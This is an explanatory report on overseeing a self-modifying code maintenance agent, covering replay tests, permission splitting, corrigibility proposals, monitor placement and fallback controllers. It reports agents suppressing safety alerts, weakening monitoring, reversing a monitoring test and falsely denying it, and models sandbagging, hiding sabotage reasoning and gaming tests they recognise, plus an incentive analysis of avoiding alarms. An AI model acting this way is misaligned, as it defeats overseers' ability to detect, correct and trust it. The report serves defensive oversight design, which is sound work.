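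Neither law is likely to cover the maintenance agent, but the company can borrow the FDA's requirement that each planned change come with a test and a pass mark. "New model versions are allowed" is a weak entry in a transition envelope. A better one would be "a new version from the same supplier is allowed if it fails no more than six of our 200 test tasks and passes every task that involves security".

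### Replaying old tasks before keeping a change

A change that corrects one failure can easily cause another. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when agents write rules for themselves. After a failure, the agent could propose a new rule, such as a reminder to check a file before editing it. A separate program, outside the agent's control, determined whether the rule was kept.

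Where it could, the program replayed old sessions with the rule in force. It replayed up to three sessions with the failure that had prompted the rule and up to two protected sessions, in which the agent had scored well on at least some measures. To pass, the rule had to improve the failing measure by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at least one failed session, and could not lower any measure by that much in any replayed session.

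Based on replay, the program accepted 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 had fixed their target but visibly damaged something else. These were about a third of the 631 rules that fixed their target. A company that checked only whether a change fixed the problem would have kept all 631.

Even so, a check of five sessions will miss a lot. If a rule breaks 5% of the tasks that used to work, two randomly chosen protected sessions have about a 10% chance of including one of those tasks. By the 3/*n* rule, the company would need about 60 protected sessions to raise that chance to 95%. Some of the accepted rules therefore probably did damage that nobody noticed. When the program couldn't replay sessions, it monitored the next three sessions instead and didn't check for damage elsewhere. It rejected no rules on the benchmark where it had to do this every time.

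Rules can also be harmful together, even when each has passed its own test. In one configuration, an agent that wrote its own rules at first scored 0.017 higher than an unmodified agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. By the last quarter of the tasks, its active rules had grown from 13 to 70 and it scored 0.016 lower. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the agent may have had too much to read. Tayebati and colleagues used a second program to retest the whole set, but it checked for drops of 0.05 on stored failures and could not detect a small decline across all tasks. The company should therefore limit how many notes its agent keeps and occasionally compare the agent with a copy that has none.

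Agents with the self-healing software scored higher than unmodified ones in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were statistically clear. The researchers didn't test an agent that kept every rule it wrote, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the gain came from rejecting bad rules. Agents with the software cost 1.72 times as much to run and took 1.7 to 7 times as long. The researchers assumed that the agent wasn't trying to defeat the check. If it were, it could write a rule that caused harm none of the measures would detect.

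### Running a changed agent beside an unchanged one

An agent that does something unsafe after changing itself might have done the same without the change. SEABench, a set of tests by Das and colleagues, controls for this by running two agents in parallel and letting only one change itself. It has 48 sequences of tasks for a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar and finances. In the early tasks, the changing agent gets feedback and can revise its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then freeze that agent and give both agents later tasks where the lesson it learned may not apply. In one case, an agent built a tool that removed private details only if the caller asked it to.

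The changed agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged ones. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged agents failed none. The safety figures can't be read as rates for ordinary use, because the researchers kept only tests that the unchanged agent had passed, then had a program reword them to look for cases where only the changed agent would fail.

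A fairer comparison includes every version of the tests that the search tried. The changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). Only the changed agent failed in 514 cases, and only the unchanged agent failed in 242. These counts should have been about equal if the changes had made no difference. Because the tests still come from a search for failures, the 8-point gap is evidence that self-modification can make an agent less safe, but it can't be used to estimate how much less safe the maintenance agent would become.

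The trace monitor described earlier, which caught 70.9% of harmful outputs overall, caught about 90% when the agent had changed its instructions or memory but only 54.8% when it had changed its tools or skills. An agent can call a faulty tool without any sign of trouble in its reasoning, because the fault is in the tool's code. The maintenance company should therefore test new scripts directly and not rely on the agent's trace.

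### Slow decline and sudden collapse

Some changes make an agent less safe gradually, while others do so in one step. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports both. It tracked language models that improve by writing their own coding problems and training on the solutions. The models' safety scores drifted downward over 200 training steps, and the same kind of decline occurred even when the self-written training data contained nothing openly harmful.

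Memory could have a much more sudden effect. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and apparently concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. This suggests that one remembered event can be enough to make an agent unsafe, though the exact timing is uncertain because the test used only ten queries at a time.

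A large coding model initially refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. After three rounds of saving lessons from ordinary programming work, it refused only 54.4% with those lessons in view. When the researchers told it to treat the lessons as references and decide for itself, refusals rose only to 66.9%. In another experiment, a program optimised how an agent produced code. The resulting procedure looked harmless, as it simply wrote three answers and combined them into one. But refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the procedure favoured more detailed answers, including more detailed harmful ones.

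Agents were also poor judges of tools they found online. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, and the best of six models refused only 7.3% of them. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised its refusal rate to 69%, but it would still install nearly a third of the malicious tools.

The company can detect a slow decline by running the cumulative-sum test on the results of the fixed test tasks, but to catch a sudden collapse it has to test the agent whenever the agent changes how it makes decisions. If the company tested only on Mondays and the agent saved a harmful note on Tuesday, the agent could do some 6,000 tasks before anyone noticed.

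### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can change behaviour that seems unrelated to what the trainer wanted to teach. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

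The insecure code was not enough by itself to cause this misalignment. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the trained model did not become misaligned. The researchers also made a version that misbehaved only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt and seemed normal otherwise.

These models learned from examples that researchers had chosen because they were flawed, whereas the self-training models in Shao and colleagues' study wrote their own examples. But the maintenance company could produce a similarly flawed training set by accident. If it fine-tuned the agent on last year's merges, and some of them quietly disabled security checks, the agent might learn to behave badly outside coding as well as to write such code. A test of coding skill alone wouldn't detect that, so the company should also ask the retrained agent questions unrelated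 to its job.

Persona vectors are a way to look for such changes inside the model. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025. For a trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), they had a model answer questions under instructions that encouraged the trait and under instructions that discouraged it. They averaged the model's activations over each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other:

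*v* = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it).

The vector *v* is a direction in the model's activations that is associated with the trait. To check a retrained model, the company gives the old and new versions the same prompts and measures how far the average activations have moved along *v*. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, this movement correlated strongly with how much of the trait the retrained models showed (coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97). The researchers could also use the vectors to flag suspect training examples before training.

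The main experiments used two fairly small open models, and the method covers only traits that someone has named. Like the probes discussed earlier, it needs access to the weights. A large movement seems a better reason to run more tests than to reduce the system's authority directly.

### Copies and rollbacks

A company that approves each copy of an agent separately can unintentionally multiply the agent's authority. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent is allowed to spend 100 units of money and run as one process. It produces two modified copies, and each passes the test for a successor. If each copy inherits the original permissions, together they can spend 200 units and run as two processes.

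Zhu and Wang propose dividing the original's authority among its copies instead of duplicating it. If the original has already used 30 of its 100 units, its two copies share the remaining 70. Likewise, if the maintenance agent may merge 1,000 changes a day, it could split into a Python copy with a limit of 600 and a Java copy with a limit of 400. The original loses its authority in the same step that gives the copies theirs, so a crash can't leave all three active.

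Copies can also combine permissions that nobody meant to combine. If one copy may read customer records and another may send messages outside the company, together they can leak the records. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prevent such a leak, since reading and sending may each fall within a ceiling. Zhu and Wang require a single grant to cover the complete action, which helps only if the monitor can detect that the two steps are parts of the same action.

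When a company withdraws an agent's authority, the withdrawal must also apply to every copy descended from that agent, including one that is switched off at the time and starts a week later with an old permission in its files. Zhu and Wang's scheme checks a copy's whole line of descent at each consequential action. After a withdrawal, a copy can continue only if someone issues it a new grant of authority that doesn't depend on the withdrawn one.

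Rolling an agent back to an earlier version can also restore its old permissions, so an agent that has spent its budget could get it back. The restored files may be identical to ones that passed an earlier test, which is a good reason to reuse the files but not the permissions. Zhu and Wang treat the restored agent as a new generation, with a new serial number, a new decision about its authority, and only the budget its predecessor had left. Their software made the expected decision in all 64 replays of 32 prepared cases, which is evidence that the rules work as written, but not that companies will manage to route every action through them.

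A rollback also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the maintenance agent merged 40 changes while a bad note was in its memory, deleting the note leaves those changes in the code. And the same model may write the same note again the next time it runs into the same problem.

### One new note, from detection to decision

One night, the store from which the maintenance agent downloads software packages is slow. The agent gives up on checking a package's signature, which would show whether anyone had altered the package, and merges the change. It then saves a note: "Skip the signature check when the package store is slow."

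A program checks the digest of the agent's memory for changes every 20 minutes. At 2:30 it finds one and looks in the write log, which contains a new note, the task that produced it, and its source. The agent wrote the note after three failed connections and did not copy it from a web page or a package, so an attacker probably didn't plant it. The company's transition envelope allows notes about where files are and how to build the software, but not about security checks, so the program sets the note aside.

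On a strict reading of Zhang and Zhang's model, the monitor should also suspend the agent's authority, because a change occurred outside the envelope. The company has chosen a milder rule that lets the agent continue if removing the note returns the agent to its approved state. The program confirms that the digests of the agent's instructions, skills and tools are unchanged. If any had changed too, the lesson might have spread, and all of the agent's changes would go to review.

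The agent did about 14 tasks in those 20 minutes. The memory store also logs every time the agent reads a note, and the log shows that the agent read this one during three of those tasks. The program sends those three tasks to review, along with the task that produced the note. In the morning an engineer spends 40 minutes on the four changes, runs the missing signature checks, and finds that the packages are sound. The engineer records a grade 1 event, and the agent keeps its right to merge, because the company's written rules didn't explicitly require the check for this store and the agent had mentioned each skipped check in its merge description.

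A slow package store is a real problem, so the engineer still has to decide whether the note is any good. To test it, the engineer has the agent redo 60 old tasks in a copy of the company's systems, once with the note and once without. The engineer makes the store slow in 20 of the tasks and plants an altered package in five of those. The agent finishes sooner with the note but merges all five altered packages, while it merges none of them without the note.

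The engineer rejects the note and writes another: "When the package store is slow, wait ten minutes and check the signature again. If that fails, open the change for review." The agent repeats the 60 tasks with the new note and does no worse on any of them. By the 3/*n* rule, the company can be 95% confident that the note worsens performance on fewer than 5% of similar tasks, which is acceptable for a note that only adds caution. The engineer adds it to the agent's memory, records the reason and the test results, and updates the approved digest.

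The process takes the engineer about two hours. If the agent wrote five notes like this every day, the company would need more than one full-time engineer to judge them. The company can reduce the work by adding more kinds of harmless note to the envelope, but a note that weakens a check should always go to a person.

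## Keeping triggers reliable when the system can influence them

The company caught the note about package signatures because the agent could not alter the digest program or the write log. An agent whose job is to edit code may well be able to reach the code that monitors it. A trigger can also give the agent a reason to interfere, because it reduces the agent's autonomy.

### What a system gains by avoiding an alarm

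Suppose a system acts as if keeping its authority were worth *V*. It need not want anything in the human sense. If training rewarded the maintenance agent for merged changes, it may act this way simply because it can merge more with authority than without. Now suppose the chance of an alarm is *q*, and some action would lower it to *r* at a cost of *c*. The action pays when

(*q* − *r*)*V* > *c*.

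If an alarm would make the agent lose a day's work, *V* is 1,000 merged changes. Cutting the chance of an alarm from 5% to 1% then saves the agent 40 merged changes on average, so the agent gains even if the cut takes as much effort as 39 merged changes.

Careful work also lowers the chance of an alarm, so the inequality applies equally to careful work and to interference with the monitor. The company wants careful work to be the better option for the agent. It can keep the monitor out of the agent's reach, so that interference hardly changes *q*. It can also choose milder responses, because a trigger that stops the agent for a month creates about 30 times as much incentive to avoid an alarm as one that stops it for a day. Stopping every copy after interference, as the grading scale requires, raises *c*, but only if somebody detects the interference.

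### Proposals to remove the incentive

Some researchers have tried to design agents that have no reason to resist correction, a property they call corrigibility. Most of this work concerns shutdown, but an agent can also have reason to resist a trigger that only lowers its authority.

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and Nate Soares and colleagues developed it in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. The idea is to compensate the agent for whatever an alarm would cost it. Suppose the agent's work is worth 100 if it keeps its authority and 20 if an alarm sounds. Its designers add 80 to its score after an alarm, so the expected value is

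(1 − *q*) × 100 + *q* × (20 + 80) = 100,

whatever *q* is. The agent gains nothing by preventing the alarm or by setting it off.

But the agent also has no reason to keep the trigger working. If deleting the trigger's code would make a task slightly easier, the agent expects slightly more than 100 from deleting it, so it does. Soares and colleagues pointed out that such an agent also has no reason to make the agents it builds obey the trigger. Because the compensation cancels the effect of an alarm, the agent plans as though no alarm will ever sound, and would not bother to leave its work in a state that an engineer could take over.

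Laurent Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied what agents learn from being interrupted. Suppose engineers take over whenever the maintenance agent works on the payment code. An agent that learns from its results may find that payment tasks score badly and start to avoid them, or to avoid the engineers. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, given enough experience, it learns to act as it would have without interruptions. They proved that a standard method, Q-learning, already has this property, because it rates each step by the best action that could follow, whichever action the agent actually takes next. A related method, Sarsa, needs a small change to be safely interruptible.

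The proof requires that people leave the agent alone often enough for it to keep exploring, and the guarantee holds only in the long run. Developers usually train language models with methods that do learn from what actually happened next. A language model can also read about a trigger in the company's documentation and reason about it before the trigger ever fires, which the theorem doesn't cover.

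In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, an agent lets people stop it because it is unsure what they want. Suppose the agent thinks a code change has an 80% chance of saving ten hours and a 20% chance of wasting twenty. Merging it saves 4 hours on average (8 − 4), and doing nothing saves 0. If the agent waits for an engineer who knows whether the change is good, the engineer will block it only if it is bad, so waiting saves 8 hours on average.

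The advantage of waiting shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. At 99% confidence, merging is worth 9.7 hours and waiting is worth 9.9, so asking the engineer isn't worthwhile if it takes more than 12 minutes. If the engineer also decides wrongly one time in ten, waiting is worth only 8.9 hours, so the agent does better by ignoring the engineer. An agent that is confident and wrong has the same incentive. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a mistake in how the designers describe the possible goals can remove the agent's reason to obey a shutdown command.

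Elliott Thornley proposes agents with incomplete preferences. Someone with incomplete preferences may be unable to rank two careers even after one salary rises by $100, whereas someone indifferent between tea and coffee will take the coffee if it comes with a penny. Thornley wants an agent to be similarly unable to rank being shut down earlier or later, while still preferring to do its task well rather than badly over any given length of time. The agent then won't give up anything to change when shutdown happens. This is more robust than compensation, which has to be exact. If the designers in the earlier example added 81 instead of 80, the agent would gain by setting off the alarm.

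Thornley and colleagues trained small agents in simple grid worlds by reducing the reward whenever an agent kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length and still did the task well. For a regression trigger, designers would have to replace "length" with "level of authority". An agent of this kind would presumably still drop a trigger if that made its work easier both with and without an alarm. Researchers also disagree about whether such preferences last. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better by committing to fill them. Sami Petersen replied that such an agent can avoid the loss by taking into account the options it has already passed up.

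All four proposals require control over what an agent values or how it learns. A company that rents its model has neither.

### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the monitoring of AI misbehaviour during ordinary coding work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the fullest account. On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employee feedback in Slack, a workplace chat service, and told it not to post anything there while it searched. When a monitor in the software it was working on stalled, the agent considered whether this instruction also covered automatic safety alerts. The agent first concluded that the instruction did not cover them, and a subordinate agent agreed and warned against silencing them.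 The first agent then changed its conclusion and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording what it found, but no human received an alert.

In the other case, from 6 October, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program's design from a reference version without changing the user's existing tools. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. The agent weakened that instruction when it passed the job to a subordinate, and both then read the weaker wording as permission to leave the monitor out. They also reversed the automated test that was supposed to guarantee monitoring. When the user asked directly whether the agent had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

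OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating, the only one that pages its security team immediately, and nothing stopped either run automatically. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* adds that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes OpenAI as having no "satisfying explanation for this behaviour". The agents may not have understood why the monitoring mattered, or they may have a tendency to evade monitoring and look for reasons to justify it. OpenAI plans to investigate with paired tests, among other methods. One pair might be two copying jobs, one where the reference version lacks a monitor and one where it lacks a backup system. If agents dropped the monitor in 30 runs out of 100 and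 the backups in 28, they would seem careless about safeguards in general. If they dropped the backups in only five, general carelessness would not explain why they dropped the monitor so much more often. The false denial is harder to explain as careless copying, although a model can also give a wrong answer because it has lost track of its own changes.

Someone designing a trigger doesn't have to wait for the answer, because the inequality holds even when *V* is zero, provided that *c* is negative (that is, removing the monitor makes the task easier). An agent with no interest in its own authority can therefore disable a trigger just because the trigger makes its task harder.

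### Do present agents plan around oversight?

Kaptein and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that their scheme for governing agents assumes the agents do not model the governing software to plan actions that stay below its alarm levels. They considered this assumption fragile but reasonable for current agents, which had no lasting picture of themselves between tasks and nothing to gain from evasion. An agent with a long memory, access to its own risk scores and a task that conflicts with the rules could learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each look acceptable.

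Seven months later, OpenAI's two agents had reasoned explicitly about a monitor and then weakened it. This contradicts the first part of the assumption, because the agents took the oversight into account, but not the second, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that they were trying to hide another forbidden act.

Tests give further reasons for doubt. Forkast reports that AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol anticipated how it might be monitored and took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning traces. These results show what Astra can do when asked, so they suggest that *c* is falling but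 don't establish that *V* is above zero.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer serious misalignment flags than Sol. But OpenAI's judge based those flags on the reasoning trace, and the same document reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. The judge may therefore have missed more of Astra's misalignment, which could explain some of the difference. It is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because Astra also did better in tests that scored its actions.

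Kaptein and colleagues suggest that a monitor could simulate where a series of steps is heading before it permits the next one. Such a monitor might detect that three small login changes will add up to a large one. Nobody has shown that this works reliably, so it is safer for the company to design its monitoring as if the agent might plan around it.

### Systems that recognise tests

The company's evidence about the agent comes partly from tests, and the agent may be able to tell a test from real work. OpenAI calls reasoning about grading, reward or monitoring "metagaming". If the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to show, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming". OpenAI considers metagaming harmless in itself, but says a model must do it to get around a monitor, and warns that models may stop writing this reasoning down.

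*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. According to Forkast, the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol reports that the model showed more written metagaming than GPT-5.5.

A model that thinks it is being tested can behave worse than it would in real use, as well as better. One test in the Astra system card measures whether a model tries to get around a barrier, such as a refusal of access. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Part of the gap seems to come from what a model believes a test is measuring. For instance, a model that thinks a refusal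 of access is a test of persistence may try harder to get around it than it would in real use.

The models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. The company can therefore trust a comparison between two versions of its agent more than either version's failure rate in tests. It should be especially careful about using that rate to set an alarm level.

A clean record is also weaker evidence if the agent recognised some of the tests. Suppose it passes 60 planted tasks that each give it a chance to misbehave. If it recognised none of them, the company can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tasks is below 5%. If it recognised 48 and behaved well for that reason, only the other 12 count, and the bound rises to about 22%. Searching the agent's traces for signs of recognition gives only a minimum number of tasks to exclude, since it may have recognised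 others without leaving any sign.

Tests built from real work are harder to recognise as tests. OpenAI takes recorded tasks and has different models continue from the same point, while another model imitates the tools' responses. An inconsistent response can still reveal the simulation, and newer models are better at noticing. The maintenance company could reduce this problem by running old tasks in a complete copy of its systems, where the tools give real responses.

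### Whether a system's own report should count

The maintenance agent could report its own faults, and such a report is much better evidence than a report that nothing went wrong. Suppose the agent reports 40% of its serious failures and wrongly reports a failure in 0.1% of sound tasks. A failure report is then 400 times as likely after a serious failure as after a sound task. If one task in 10,000 is a serious failure, a failure report raises the probability that the task failed seriously from 0.01% to nearly 4%. If the agent reports no failure, the probability falls only to 0.006%.

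The agents' own reports in the October cases were misleading. The agent that silenced the alerts told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, which was true but did not mention the alerts. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the other agent "falsely claimed" it had not removed the monitor. Forkast reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about sabotage without disclosing it in 76% of the runs where it actively continued the sabotage. Newer models such as Astra may be more candid. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

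The company has defined concealment as a report that contradicts the record, so an accurate but evasive report would not count. The company can close much of this gap by asking the system one specific question after every task: "Did you change anything that monitors, tests or reports on your work?" A false "no" contradicts the record and so counts as concealment.

Whether an agent has reason to answer honestly depends on what follows. Let *d* be the chance that the company would discover a fault anyway, *A* what the agent loses by admitting it, and *H* what it loses if the company finds out that it hid the fault. Admitting is better for the agent when

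*A* < *dH*.

If the company finds 30% of the faults an agent hides, the penalty for admitting a fault has to be less than 30% of the penalty for hiding one. A rule that demotes the agent equally in both cases gives it an incentive to hide faults.

The grading scale already rates a concealed act as more severe than the same act reported openly. But the company can't ignore a dangerous fault just because the agent admitted it. It should still send the affected kind of work to review, while letting the agent keep its other permissions. Similarly, American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for inadvertent violations that pilots report within ten days, but they still correct the hazard.

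Losing authority affects an agent's honesty only if the agent takes the loss into account or the loss influences its training. The second is easier to cause by accident. If the company fine-tunes the agent on tasks that went smoothly, it leaves out those in which the agent admitted a fault, and so teaches it not to admit faults. Similarly, penalising a model for flagged thoughts teaches it to leave them out of its trace. In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried a remedy in which a model gives its answer and then writes a separate "confession" about any rules it broke. The grader rewards the confession only for honesty and does not use it to mark down the answer. The model still can't report faults it hasn't noticed.

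### Putting the monitor out of reach

The maintenance agent should not have permission to change its monitors, their settings, the list of people who receive alerts, or the tests that check that monitoring is on. In the October cases, agents could change all four while doing ordinary work. The company should keep all four in a separate code repository and require two engineers to approve any change.

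Kaptein and colleagues point out that an instruction in an agent's prompt makes a violation less likely but can't prevent one, and that checks running inside the agent's own process operate under the agent's authority. They distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the monitor and could skip the call, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing through the monitor. Both enforcement and Zhang and Zhang's proof depend on the agent having no way to bypass the monitor, so the company also has to restrict where the agent's code can run.

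The monitoring must also cover whatever the agent starts. OpenAI's agents launched software that ran unmonitored, even though the agents themselves were still being monitored. If the company's platform attaches a monitor to every new program and blocks any program without one, monitoring doesn't depend on an agent remembering to set it up.

OpenAI has taken a partly different approach. It gave Auto-Review, a second model that examines risky actions by its coding agents, specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. Auto-Review was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, but evidently did not prevent these two. The new instructions will probably help it catch more, but removing the permission doesn't depend on a model's judgement. OpenAI also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of work and to automatically terminate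 any work that falls short, which is closer to enforcement.

### Treating silence as an alarm

In the company's trigger table, a monitor that sends no report for ten minutes counts as a failure. This also changes the agent's incentive, because if disabling the monitor is certain to set off the trigger, *r* is 1 and disabling it can only raise the agent's chance of losing authority.

Kaptein and colleagues recommend the same default for single actions: if the monitor doesn't respond in time, the action does not run. This means work is lost whenever the monitor fails for innocent reasons. If it is unavailable 1% of the time, about ten of the agent's tasks wait each day. A second monitor that fails independently would reduce that to one task every ten days.

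On 3 October the monitor was still running and recording, but its connection to the people who should have read its alerts had failed. A regular signal from the monitor wouldn't have revealed this, so the company has to check the whole chain. Once a day, a program outside the agent's reach can send a test alarm through the usual route, and if the engineer on duty doesn't acknowledge it within 30 minutes, the agent stops merging.

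### Testing the monitor with planted cases

A monitor can report on time and still miss nearly all the problems it should catch. To measure what it misses, the company can use a copy of its systems that customers never use and plant cases there whose answers it knows, such as a change that quietly weakens a login check. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

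If the company plants two cases a day, it will have 60 after a month. If the monitor catches all of them, the company can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of such cases. If it misses ten, the miss rate is probably between 8% and 29%, and the company should recalculate how much it can rely on the absence of an alert. Someone outside the agent's reach should keep the list of planted cases, and the company should keep the cases out of training data. It should also vary them, because 60 versions of one trick would show little about whether the monitor catches other tricks.

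Recorded incidents make good planted cases. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on the tests where the Hugging Face attack began, but it has since replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its new monitors switched on. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report in Spanish, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. No independent body has published a check of this replay, and OpenAI expanded the monitoring with that incident in mind. A live detection from September is more persuasive. When a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated, the monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later.

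Planted cases cover only failures that somebody has imagined. To look for others, OpenAI reviews a random sample of what its cheapest monitor lets through. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* puts the share at 5%. The most sensitive work skips that monitor and goes straight to a more thorough one. A sample this small can find common problems but will usually miss rare ones. If the cheapest monitor misses three bad tasks in a month, the sample has only a 14% chance of including any of them. That chance reaches 95% only when the monitor misses 59 tasks.

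The maintenance company could sample its riskiest work more heavily. If 40 of the agent's daily changes affect logins or payments, engineers can read half of them in a little over three hours, and each bad change then has an even chance of being read by someone who isn't relying on the monitor.

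## Reducing authority during a task and restoring it afterwards

Suppose one of those engineers finds that the agent has quietly weakened a login check. By then the agent is working on something else and may be halfway through a database change, with approved merges waiting in a queue. The company has to decide which permissions to withdraw at once, what to do about the unfinished work, and later, what would justify giving the permissions back.

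### What to take away first

Shajari lists eleven dimensions of authority, each of which can be reduced separately. A reduction therefore doesn't have to be a move down a single scale, such as the maintenance agent's four levels, which run from proposing changes to deploying them. The table applies six of the dimensions to the maintenance agent, using invented figures.

| Dimension | Possible reduction | Cost per day |
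|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | An engineer must approve any deletion of stored data | 5 approvals, 50 minutes |
| Resources | Engineers review every change to login and payment code | 40 reviews, about 7 hours |
| Value | The agent may spend $50 on rented computers instead of $500 | Slower tests |
| Delegation | The agent may not start subordinate agents | Slower work on large tasks |
| Environment | The agent works only in a copy of the company's systems | 1,000 changes to check and transfer, 167 hours |
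| Duration | Permissions lapse after eight hours unless an engineer renews them | 3 renewals, 30 minutes |

It makes sense to start with the restrictions that prevent the most harm for the work they require. Approving five deletions takes less than an hour and guards against permanent losses. The Business Times' *Agentic AI needs an undo button* argues more generally that businesses should decide how much autonomy to give agents based on how recoverable their actions are. Delegation is also worth restricting early, because engineers would otherwise have to track down every subordinate agent that started after the alarm.

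The cause of the alarm can change which permissions the company should remove first. If the agent copied customer records into a public log, the company should first block it from sending data outside, even if every merge it makes is easy to undo. If the agent hid something, the company should remove its ability to alter logs and saved notes, because engineers need those records to find out what happened.

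Some changes reduce an agent's authority in one respect and increase it in another. For example, the company might stop the agent from merging but let it start ten subordinate agents to prepare more proposals. Shajari calls the states before and after such a change incomparable. Zhang and Zhang require evidence for such a change, as they do for an increase. Without that rule, a company could widen an agent's authority while believing it had narrowed it.

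Reducing an agent's authority can also leave it with a task it has no permitted way to finish. In AISI's simulated attacks, some agents overstepped after a faulty instruction led them to believe there was no permitted solution. The company should therefore tell the agent which tasks to drop, and accept "I can't finish this with my present permissions" as a complete answer.

### A half-finished database change

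Suppose the agent is replacing a column of a million customers' full names with two columns, one for first names and one for surnames. It will add two empty columns, copy the names across in batches of 10,000, switch the company's programs to the new columns, and delete the old column. An alarm sounds when it has copied 600,000 names.

If the programs still use the old column, the agent can stop immediately, because nothing reads the partly filled new columns. If the agent switched the programs too early, 400,000 customers now have no name on their invoices, and stopping the agent leaves them that way until someone else finishes the job. If it stops in the middle of a batch, the database may also keep the affected rows locked for a while, making other programs wait.

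Databases have a partial remedy called a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. Engineers usually avoid putting a million rows into one transaction because it could block other programs for too long. They can split the work into batches instead and make each batch its own transaction. If the agent loses its connection during a batch, the database undoes that batch. The agent can stop safely after each completed batch. The company can require safe stopping points in every long task and have the trigger take effect at the next one. If a batch takes two seconds, the delay hardly matters.

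The best fallback state changes as the task proceeds. Before the programs switch to the new column, the best fallback is to stop. After the switch, it is to return them to the old column, which works only if they have kept that column up to date. After the old column is deleted, the company can only continue or restore a backup, and restoring last night's backup would lose the records of customers added today.

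### A simpler controller in reserve

An agent that has merely made a mistake can finish or undo the database change under supervision, but if its goals are in doubt, something else should do that work. Control engineers faced a similar problem with complicated controllers that they could not fully verify. Lui Sha described a solution, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The complicated controller normally runs the system, and a separate decision module switches to a simpler, verified controller when necessary. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

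The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system within its safety limits. Let *R* be the set of states from which it can do this. The module lets the complicated controller act only if the next state will also be in *R*. An aircraft could leave *R* while still flying normally if it reached a speed and angle from which the simple controller could not recover.

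For the database, the simple controller can be a short script that returns the programs to the old column. Engineers can test it every week on a copy of the database. *R* is then every state in which the old column exists and is up to date, and deleting that column takes the system out of *R*. The trigger therefore has to block the deletion, because even an immediate alarm afterwards would come too late for the script to work.

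The agent must lose its access in the same step that gives the script access, as Zhu and Wang require when one version of an agent replaces another. If the agent were still moving programs to the new columns while the script moved them back, the two could cause a mess that neither would cause alone.

Engineers can often calculate *R* for an aircraft from its equations of motion. A software company has no such equations, so it has to list the steps that would make recovery impossible, and it will probably miss some. Even an imperfect fallback makes people less hesitant to use a trigger, because they have less reason to fear its effects. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorise emergency shutdowns of infrastructure if they know the resulting harm will be manageable.

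### Handing control to a person

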